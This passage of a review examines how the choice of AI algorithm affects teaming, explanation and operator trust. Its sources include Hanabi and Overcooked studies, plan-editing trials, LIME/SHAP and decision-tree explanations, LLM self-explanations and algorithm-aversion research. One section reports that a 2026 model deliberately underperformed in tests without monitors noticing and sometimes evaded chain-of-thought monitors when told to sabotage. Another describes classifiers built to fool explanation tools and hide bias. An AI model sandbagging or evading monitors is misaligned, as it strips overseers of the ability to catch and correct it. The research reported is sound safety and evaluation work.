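The rule-based agent came close to the human partner, with no statistically significant difference in the sense of teaming. The human and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7 on the cooperativity item closest to predictability, while the learned agent averaged 2.3. Participants did not know during play whether a partner was human, but they found out before they filled in the questionnaires. This may have affected the comparison between the human and the agents, but it cannot easily explain the gap between the two agents.

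Another likely cause of the gap is that Rainbow learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner tend to play badly with anyone else. Piers got its rules from human play, whereas Rainbow had no such preparation for human partners. Attig and colleagues expected Rainbow to come last, and needed it to, so that they could test whether their questionnaires distinguished good partners from poor ones. The results therefore confirm that people notice a badly matched learned partner and rate it much lower. They provide little evidence on whether people would object to a learned agent trained to play with people, which Other-Play tests better. The study also does not relate the ratings to performance, which Attig and colleagues leave to later work.

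### Training an agent for human partners

An agent can combine hand-written and learned parts. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes one such agent, Cyclone, which plays Hanabi. Its designer gave it twelve factors that human players care about, such as playing a playable card or keeping to a common convention about hints, and training set the weight of each factor. Cyclone scores each possible move by multiplying each factor's weight by the chance that the move will bring that factor about, then adding up the results. It takes the move with the highest total.

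In a simplified version with two factors, playing a playable card has a weight of 1 and discarding a safe card has a weight of 0.1. If a card is certainly safe to discard but only 50% likely to be playable, discarding it is worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and playing it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Cyclone plays it. A partner who knew the weights could work this out, but doing so for twelve factors and every legal move would take far too long during a game.

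Kantack recorded 376 of his own Hanabi decisions and adjusted the weights until one version of the agent matched 64% of them. He then trained a second version to score well when playing with this imitation of him. The second version won a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, averaging 16.5 points with 21 people it had never played with, about four points more than a leading learned agent.

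Even this fairly readable agent can surprise a partner. Human players tend to guard their 5s, because a discarded 5 can never be played and the team loses its chance of a perfect score. Cyclone maximizes the average score instead, so once the deck is down to 29 cards, it freely discards any 5 whose colour has no cards on the table yet. Without warning, a partner might well conclude that the agent was broken, but one sentence beforehand would prepare them. With a learned policy, someone would have to discover the habit in its behaviour before they could warn partners about it.

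The contest measured scores, not understanding, and Cyclone differed from its rivals in both structure and training. Carroll and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it as often as they can. One set of agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, and another trained with a model that imitated people. The researchers built this model from part of their recordings of human players, about 16 games for each kitchen layout. Both sets of agents used neural networks and the same basic learning algorithm, so neither was easier to interpret.

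The first test paired the agents with a separate model that imitated human play, built from the rest of the recordings. The self-play agents did far worse with this model than with copies of themselves, and the agents trained on human data did better with it than the self-play agents. With real people the pattern was weaker, but the human-trained agent still outscored the others in most of the kitchens, significantly in some.

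A planner in the same study had similar trouble. In one illustration, a person stands next to the plates and a finished soup, while the agent stands by a pot that needs another onion. An observer would guess that the person is about to pick up a plate. But the most efficient plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, so a planner that assumes a perfect partner sends the agent for a plate too. Giving the planner an accurate model of human behaviour improved results, but an inaccurate model could make them much worse because the agent got stuck.

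So two equally opaque agents can differ a good deal as teammates, and a tester who asks only what type of algorithm each one uses will miss this. But the Overcooked study measured how many soups were made and did not test whether people could predict the agents' actions. Carroll and colleagues attributed the gains to the agent's adapting to the person. An agent that adapts may be pleasant to work with and still hard to predict, because its next move depends on its reading of the operator.

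Later work shows that even a varied pool of training partners can be too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with varied partners who were all skilled at making onion soup. When a person set out to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper's remedy is to add partners with different preferences to the pool, even preferences that earn fewer points.

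*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a trial of four agents with 25 people. Only the agent trained on a wide range of conventions led to a higher average score than an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and applied to one kitchen.

### Predictable and legible motion

Besides adapting to the operator, an agent can be a better partner by moving in a way that shows what it is going to do. In a 2013 study of robot motion, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished between two properties that people often treat as the same. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion.

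If the soldier knows that the truck is heading for the forest road, she expects it to drive straight up the middle to the fork and turn right at the last moment, and a truck that does this is predictable. But if she doesn't know which road it will take, she can't tell from that approach until it starts to turn. A truck that moves to the right-hand side 50 metres early takes a slightly odd line, but she can tell which road it will take while she still has time to stop it.

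Legibility and predictability can therefore conflict. According to Siu and colleagues, Dragan and her co-authors argued that legibility matters more when a person and a robot work closely together. That seems right for an operator who has a stop button and ten seconds to use it. Predictability is more useful to a logistics officer who has set the destination and only wants the truck to keep to the expected route.

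Siu and colleagues applied the same distinction to Hanabi. They used questions about understanding the agent's intentions to measure legibility, and questions about its reliability to measure predictability. Reliability is only a rough measure of predictability, since a partner can consistently play well in ways that nobody foresees.

Changing how an agent moves usually means changing its policy or its training. A display can sometimes help operators predict the agent with less work. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked that draws the AI cook's predicted next few moves as a trail of arrows. Two arrows to the right and one upwards suggest that it is taking its ingredient to the pot in the top corner. A separate predictor produces the arrows, so they can be drawn even for an agent that doesn't plan. In that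 case they are only a forecast of what the agent will do, and an operator who treats them as its settled intention will sometimes expect the wrong move.

### Plans from language-model agents

A language-model agent can write a plan, which seems to let users foresee its actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a trip to Japan, and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation.

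The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the actions as the agent proposed them, a third could do both and the last could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the original plans were sound and three had flaws.

People trusted nearly all the plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 81% and 97% trusted each sound plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one. Averaged over all six tasks, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, which is the score a person would get by trusting every plan without reading it.

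Being able to edit the plans did not improve this. He et al. had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does, but the flawed plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing did help with one flaw. The currency task required two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step. Because the system turned each main step into exactly one action, it always left out an exchange. No participant who had to accept the plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could split the step. To foresee the problem, participants had to know how the system converted steps into actions, which the tutorial explained but the plan did not show.

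However, people also made good plans worse. The original plans for the alarm, flight and travel tasks all had the top quality rating of 5, and editing lowered their average ratings to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the success rate was 95% in the group that could change nothing and 75% in the group that could only edit the plan.

Correcting the agent's actions as it worked did less harm, though it helped significantly on only one task, the Japan trip. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Supervising the steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most supervisors still let the wrong itinerary through. People who took part in the planning or execution also reported a higher workload and less confidence.

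The agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where the final plan was sound, about a third. These cases are the most direct evidence on foresight, because an operator who had read the plan carefully and correctly approved it would have had no warning. In nearly half of the failures, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In most of the others, it produced no valid action.

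GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, and current agents should make fewer of these mistakes, so the study's failure rates are a poor guide to theirs. The readiness to trust a tidy plan may well persist, because it comes from people rather than the model, but somebody would have to repeat the study with a newer agent to know. Better agents could make checking harder, because an operator who has approved fifty good plans in a row has less reason to read the next one closely. The stakes in the study were also low, since participants worked in a simulation and earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result.

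He et al. suggest showing each step of the plan with the action the agent expects to take. In the currency task, a participant would have seen only one exchange listed, although the request called for two. The researchers also suggest letting the agent run the whole task in simulation first, so that people can see the results before deciding whether to change the plan. For the supply trucks, the simulation would show the soldier where the convoy ends up as well as its planned route, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated mud behaved like real mud.

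## Which algorithms can give explanations an operator understands

A plan or a simulation can show the soldier where the convoy will end up, but she may also want to know why the planner chose that route before she approves it. With an interpretable model, the screen can show her the rule that produced the answer. With an opaque model, she gets only a post hoc explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite Cynthia Rudin's warning that such explanations may be misleading approximations of what the model computes.

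### One refusal explained three ways

The farm track in the earlier example has a slope of 8 degrees and 22 mm of rain, and the truck weighs 6 tonnes. The classifier labels the track impassable, and the soldier asks why.

If the classifier is the three-rule list, the screen can show the operator rule 2 (over 20 mm of rain and over 5 tonnes), which gives the cause and both limits.

Suppose instead that the classifier is a deep network. One option is *attribution*, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A common way to do this is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. The share of input i is

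φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have typical ones. In words, one switches the inputs from typical to actual in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when i is switched.

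With the slope held fixed, only rain and load remain. Suppose the network gives a risk score of 0.10 for typical rain and a typical load, 0.30 with only the actual rain, 0.20 with only the actual load, and 0.90 with both. Rain adds 0.20 if it goes in first and 0.70 if it goes in second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Load adds 0.10 or 0.60, so its share is 0.35. The shares sum to 0.80, the difference between the actual score of 0.90 and the typical score of 0.10.

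The soldier now knows that rain mattered somewhat more than load. She doesn't know the limit for either one. She also doesn't know how they combine, which is a serious gap. One classifier might call the track impassable only if rain *and* load are both high, while another calls it impassable if *either* is high. If "impassable" scores 1, "passable" scores 0, and the typical case is a dry day with a light load, both classifiers give rain and load a share of 0.5 each when both are high. Unloading the truck would make the track passable under the first classifier but not the second, and she can't tell from the attribution which one she has.

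The shares also depend on what counts as typical. If the convoy is somewhere that usually gets 22 mm of rain, the share for rain is zero.

The third option is to give the nearest case in which the decision would change, which researchers call a *counterfactual explanation*. For example, the network would have passed this track with a 5-tonne load. Developers can confirm this by running the network on the changed case, but it covers only that case. The soldier can't infer that the network would pass a 5-tonne load on the next track, or after another millimetre of rain. Somebody also has to decide what "nearest" means. Hase and Bansal's version changes as few inputs as possible, so it treats a load one tonne lighter and 2 mm less rain as equally near. The soldier can unload a truck but can't change the weather, so a useful version would consider only changes she can make.

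### Clear explanations that are wrong

If an explanation is a simple rule or formula, a tester can measure its fidelity as the share of cases where it gives the same output as the model. It is also worth checking where the two disagree, because an explanation with 95% fidelity could still differ from the model on every steep track after rain.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still be of little use to an operator. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that the raw numbers inside a network are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could use them to predict anything. They also distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a reader.

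Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a plausible explanation can have very low fidelity to the model. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, make many altered copies of a case, run the model on them and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP's weighting is based on Shapley values. The altered copies often look nothing like real data. For instance, LIME can add random noise to each input, which might give a farm track negative rainfall.

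Researchers built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of real cases, so the researchers added a detector that recognized these copies and sent them to a second, harmless-looking model that used an irrelevant input. LIME and SHAP therefore largely described the second model, which was not used to decide real cases.

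LIME ranked the irrelevant input as most important for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. With one irrelevant input, race or gender lost the top ranking in 84% to 100% of cases, and with two, in about 70%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also matched the original biased decisions only 75% to 91% of the time.

A tester shouldn't suspect every attribution of being rigged, but even an honest supplier's attributions can mislead. These methods describe how a network behaves on inputs similar to the case being explained, including some that could never occur, and its behaviour on those inputs may have little to do with why it closed this track.

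### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates, each with at least one course in computer science or statistics, to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

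The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME assigned weights to inputs to show their influence on the output. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary showed the nearest case with a different output and the steps leading to it. Prototype used a different kind of network, which classified each case by its similarity to stored examples and displayed the closest one. Composite combined the other four.

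In one task, students studied 16 examples, predicted the network's output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and predicted again. In the other, they saw a case with the network's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so knowing the right answer did not help students predict its output.

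Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from 71%, and Prototype raised accuracy on edited cases by about 10 points, from 63%. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. The two gains are also uncertain, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons and chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result.

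Students gave Composite some of the highest ratings for showing why the system reached its answer, but on the income records it improved their predictions by only a third of a point. Across all the methods, ratings were not a guide to whether students predicted the system's next answer correctly. Asking operators whether an explanation is helpful is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them predict the system's answers.

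In one failure, the network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that verdict. After "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and some other words were changed, the network judged the review negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied, and it did not cover what would happen without "bittersweet". Only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students had seen explanations. Similarly, the soldier who knows that more than 20 mm of rain closes a track cannot conclude that less rain would open it.

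### Explaining a learned agent to beginners

A system that acts over many steps is harder to explain, because its actions often depend on what it predicts will happen later. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of showing those predictions to 124 students who had never studied AI. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack one of four parts of the map each turn.

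The first was *reward bars*. An agent of this kind normally estimates a single future score for each possible action. The researchers trained theirs to estimate six parts of the score separately, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones, and then add them up. The total was Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a), where s is the situation, a is the action and c is the type of reward. The agent took the action with the highest total. The bars had high fidelity because they showed the actual numbers the agent added, but they did not explain how the network arrived at each number.

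The second explanation was a *saliency map*, which highlighted the objects that most affected each estimate. Each student saw both explanations, one or neither. At each of 14 decisions, students predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Students who saw only one did not do significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars also showed that the agent often predicted penalties for hitting its own side while it was attacking the enemy. This fault arose because its training had included random attacks on its own side, and its estimates still allowed for them. Eight students noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

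No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the session. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than chance. At three of the decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. Some in the group with both explanations said they had tried to account for everything on the screen. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, even though students had eight minutes for nearly every decision.

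The soldier has only ten seconds to decide whether to press the stop button, so reward bars would probably be more useful to her in training, or to a developer looking for faults, than during that decision. Developers can show separate bars for delay, fuel and the risk of getting stuck only if they trained the planner to estimate each one separately, which is a reason to consider explanations before choosing the algorithm.

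### What gets lost in summaries and copies

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that an explanation of a single decision can miss a strategy that runs over many of them. A *policy summary* tries to convey the whole strategy with a few clips of the agent in action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes each clip as a short run of consecutive situations and actions. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), searches recordings of the agent for situations in which the choice of action greatly affects the result. A summary of the truck's planner might show three forks where a wrong turn leads into a bog, and none of the long straight roads.

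This leaves out the reasons for the actions and nearly all of the routine driving. It can also make candidates hard to compare. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important situations, so their summaries look much the same. The paper instead picks situations where the two agents disagree. Showing more clips helps only up to a point. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites research in which people learned to anticipate an agent from enough examples but could never fully anticipate some kinds of behaviour.

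Another approach is to copy the learned policy into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, call their method VIPER. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network and record what it does in each situation.
2. Train a tree to do the same.
3. Let the tree act, and look up what the network would have done in the situations that the tree gets into.
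4. Add these to the data, train a new tree and repeat, keeping the best tree at the end.

Step 3 matters because a slightly wrong tree reaches situations that the network never does. VIPER also weights each situation by the difference between the scores the network predicts for its own choice and for the worst one. The tree therefore copies the network most closely where a mistake would lower the score most. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for perfect play, compared with 7,967 for an older method.

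| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

Anyone can work through the three-node tree in their head. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with the larger trees, a person can trace the rules behind a given action but cannot work out the action unaided. The trees also took clean measurements as inputs, such as the position and speed of the ball. A tree for the truck would need another program to detect slopes and mud in camera images, and that program would very likely be a deep network.

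The copy can also have faults that the original lacks. The 31-node tree got a perfect score at simplified Pong, but a mathematical check showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could wobble and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so studying the tree would have misled someone trying to learn about the network. Bastani and colleagues add that the network might have had other faults, which they had no way of finding.

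This is a good argument for having the tree control the truck, if it performs well enough. The tree's rules are then the real reasons for what the truck does, and developers can repair them. Bastani and colleagues fixed their tree by adding one node, then proved in under five seconds that it would never lose the simplified game. Developers who want a small tree can also train one directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents a way to do this, arguing that VIPER does not get the best trade-off between size and performance.

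### Reasons written by a language model

The reason a language model gives for an answer may not match the calculation that produced the answer. The model generates the reason as it does any other text, by choosing likely words one after another, and it has learned from human writing what a good reason looks like. It can therefore give a reason for anything in ordinary English, which can make it look like the easiest algorithm to understand.

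If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, which is called a *chain of thought*. This text can affect the answer, but the network also does a great deal of calculation for each word that the text doesn't show. For example, a truck's agent might write that it avoided the farm track because of mud. Even if the track is muddy, the agent may have chosen the other road for a different reason.

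Chen and colleagues tested such explanations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest. In their best example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

To see how common this was, the researchers generated related questions and had people infer the model's answers from its explanation. They counted only questions to which the explanation implied an answer. On yes-or-no questions, people inferred correctly about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, so the explanations misled them roughly one time in five. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly better than reasons given afterwards. An explanation's precision, meaning how often people's inferences from it were right, had almost no correlation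 (about 0.01) with how convincing people found it.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how well people could predict a model without explanations, which Chen and colleagues did not. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more right answers in 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, and they report larger gains when other language models made the predictions. But the volunteers' accuracy rose very little compared with their confidence. Operators who feel that much surer may also follow wrong advice more readily.

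*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that every model evaluated gave explanations of its own answers that contained useful information about how it would answer related questions. The explanations even seemed to reveal things an outside observer could not have worked out. However, the predictor in these tests was another language model. Both papers can be right if the explanations contain useful information but people are bad at using it. Hong and Roth's results make that plausible, since their model judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. That low agreement also means that a tester can't save money by replacing operators with a language model.

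### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, usually with the help of an automated monitor. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation, which defines *monitorability* as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about what it did wrong. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI reported that monitorability was lower than in the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

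Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

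Operators usually have more ordinary questions than whether the system is sabotaging them, and Astra's written reasoning may still show why it picked a road. But if a model can leave things out of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, an operator can't take the absence of a worrying reason as evidence that there wasn't one. A newer model also isn't necessarily easier to understand, so a tester who found one version's reasoning reliable would have to check the next version too.

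The design of the network may make this worse. Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes AI safety experts who feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

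### Questions for the developer

A tester can find out a good deal about a candidate's explanations before any operator sees them, by asking its developer:

- Does the explanation come from the calculation that made the decision, or from a separate method? If there is a decision tree, does the truck run the tree or the network that the tree copies?
- How often does the explanation disagree with the model, and in which cases? An average is not enough, and the cases should resemble the operator's real work.
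- For attributions, what is the "typical" case, and do the altered inputs look like anything that could really happen?
- For nearest-case explanations, can the operator make the suggested change?
- For policy summaries, how did the developer choose the clips, and what does the agent do the rest of the time?
- For a language model, did anyone check its stated reasons against its answers to related questions, and was that on the version now on offer?
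- Can people predict the system better with the explanation than without it? Satisfaction ratings do not answer this, and neither do predictions by another AI model.
- How long did those people have to read it? If they had eight minutes and the operator will have ten seconds, the result says little about her.

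## How an algorithm's behaviour shapes trust and reliance

Most operators learn what to expect from a system by watching it work, since they never read its rules or weights. These expectations affect how much they rely on it. Alarcon and Capiola (2025) describe this process in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*. The algorithm produces cues, such as its answers, its mistakes and any explanations. The operator notices some of these and judges how trustworthy the system is. That judgement shapes her attitude towards the system, and her attitude affects whether she uses its output.

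A soldier is supervising a supply truck that follows routes chosen by a planning algorithm. In the first week, the truck takes thirty sensible roads, and she stops watching it closely. In the second week, it turns onto a farm track for no visible reason. The turn was correct because there was a crater ahead, but it may raise her opinion of the algorithm if she later learns this and lower it if she never does.

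Alarcon and Capiola, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, propose a theory but don't test it. They argue that many of the categories computer scientists use for algorithms don't correspond to differences that users can detect. If the developers replaced a tree ensemble with a deep network, the soldier would notice only if the truck or its screen behaved differently.

Second, people bring expectations with them. Some have what psychologists call a *perfect automation schema*, which combines high expectations of machines with the belief that a machine should be abandoned once it makes an error. After one mistake, they may go from relying on a system completely to ignoring it.

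### The same capability with a different search pattern

Two systems can get equally good results in ways that look very different to the person watching. Dekarske and Joshi (2021), in *Human Trust of Autonomous Agent Varies With Strategy and Capability*, tried to separate the effects of strategy and capability on trust with 14 people. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, used the same kind of task with 80 people.

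In the larger experiment, participants looked for circles with orange centres in a hidden grid of 49. They had a small spotlight and 20 seconds, too little time to search the whole grid alone. An autonomous searcher moved over the grid at the same time and left a trail. At the end it reported how many orange centres it had found, and the participant estimated the total.

The researchers varied the searcher's *capability*, which was the share of the orange centres it crossed that it reported (20%, 50% or 100%). They didn't tell participants these figures, but each level had its own searcher colour, so participants could learn them. The researchers also varied the searcher's *strategy*. The "lawnmower" searcher went back and forth row by row, the "random" searcher wandered, and the "omniscient" searcher went straight from one orange centre to the next, which looked much like wandering.

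In the first experiment, both capability and strategy had a statistically significant effect on trust, and the more legible strategies earned higher trust ratings. It makes sense to prefer a legible searcher because its trail shows a partner which ground is left to cover. In the larger experiment, people did tend to stay out of the lawnmower's area, although the researchers left a proper analysis of this for later.

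In the larger experiment, the researchers rescaled each person's trust ratings so that their lowest was 0 and their highest was 1. Average trust was about 0.2 for the searchers that reported 20%, 0.37 for those that reported 50% and 0.55 for those that reported everything. Dekarske and colleagues conclude that capability alone largely predicts trust. However, they dropped strategy from the model because the regression could not separate its effect from that of capability, so the result doesn't show that strategy made no difference. Capability also explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. Predictions improved when the model included earlier trials, which suggests that people judged a searcher partly by what they had seen before it.

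If the searchers in both experiments worked alike, another problem is that strategy affected results as well as appearance, because a searcher that goes straight to every orange centre has more to report than one that wanders. The experiments support the claim that trust depends on how a system behaves as well as how capable it is, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much behaviour matters. The 2021 Hanabi experiment also supports this claim, since people trusted the rule-based partner more although scores with the two partners did not differ significantly.

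### After a visible mistake

Equally accurate systems can also earn different levels of trust because some make more noticeable mistakes. The best-known work on this is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses the term for choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

In the first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well ten real business students had done compared with their classmates. They could earn a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, each person chose whether their own forecasts or those of a statistical model would determine the bonus for all ten students. Before choosing, some had watched the model make 15 practice forecasts, some had made 15 themselves, some had done both, and the rest had done neither.

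The model's forecasts missed by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and relying on them would have earned participants $1.78 rather than $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened in three more studies. In two of them, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and the model's error was about half of theirs.

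Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. In the four studies that allowed the comparison, people who saw the model do better still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not significant in one study.

Lower confidence in the model may explain this. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the model's errors significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a person's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

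The soldier can decide each time whether to accept the planner's route, whereas participants had to use the model for every forecast or for none. Nobody could do the participants' forecasting task well, so the model was bound to disappoint anyone who expected precision. An operator who has heard beforehand how often a system fails may react less strongly when it does, but these studies did not test that.

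Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) later ran seven preregistered studies on why people react this way. They found that people tend to avoid algorithms because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn can reduce this aversion, which is fair if the claim is true. If the truck's planner changes only when developers update it once a year, it will make the same mistake tomorrow, and the soldier is right to treat its errors as more lasting than a driver's.

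Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found another remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. People will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Allowing changes may get a system used without improving the results. In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, people often made an agent's good plans worse.

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, qualifies the original finding. It reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize. One experiment used a statistical model for numerical estimates, and another used a language model for reasoning problems. In both, people avoided the algorithm more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. People also avoided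 another person who made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. A third experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too.

If this holds up, part of what looks like prejudice against machines is a reaction to a certain kind of error. This also matters when choosing an algorithm, because different methods fail in different ways. A crew may stop trusting a planner that routes a vehicle into a pond once a month but keep trusting one that picks a slightly slow road every day, even if the slow roads waste more time in total. It is more dangerous when a system's mistakes all look reasonable, because operators can keep trusting it long after they should have stopped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) observes that current AI errors are often plausible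 but false output rather than obvious failures.

### Explanations that win agreement

Explanations may not help people notice a bad answer that looks reasonable. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. The study used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each had something to add. Participants did better with the AI's advice than alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results beyond showing the AI's confidence, and it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

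*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for test engineers, draws on other research to explain such results. People tend to use a rule of thumb to decide whether the system as a whole deserves trust, rather than reasoning about each explanation as designers often assume. The mere presence of an explanation can reassure them, even if it is false. Explanations can also lower trust, because they add to an operator's workload and can confuse her into distrusting a good system.

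*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain by checking. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

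Anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall. With the rule list for farm tracks, the soldier can also check the reported rainfall against the rain on her windscreen. She cannot check a chart showing that rain contributed 0.45 to a risk score this way. Testers comparing algorithms should therefore ask whether an operator could use each algorithm's explanation to catch a wrong answer in the time available.

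Explanations from language models are usually easy to read but often hard to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the models' accuracy with people's estimates of it. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The interface could correct some of the misplaced trust here because the model's internal confidence contained useful information that its normal wording left out.

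### What operators have been told

Operators often form an opinion of a system before seeing it in use, because a trainer or a manual has told them how good it is. Kahn and colleagues studied the effect of such claims on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar to the cadets in age and education.

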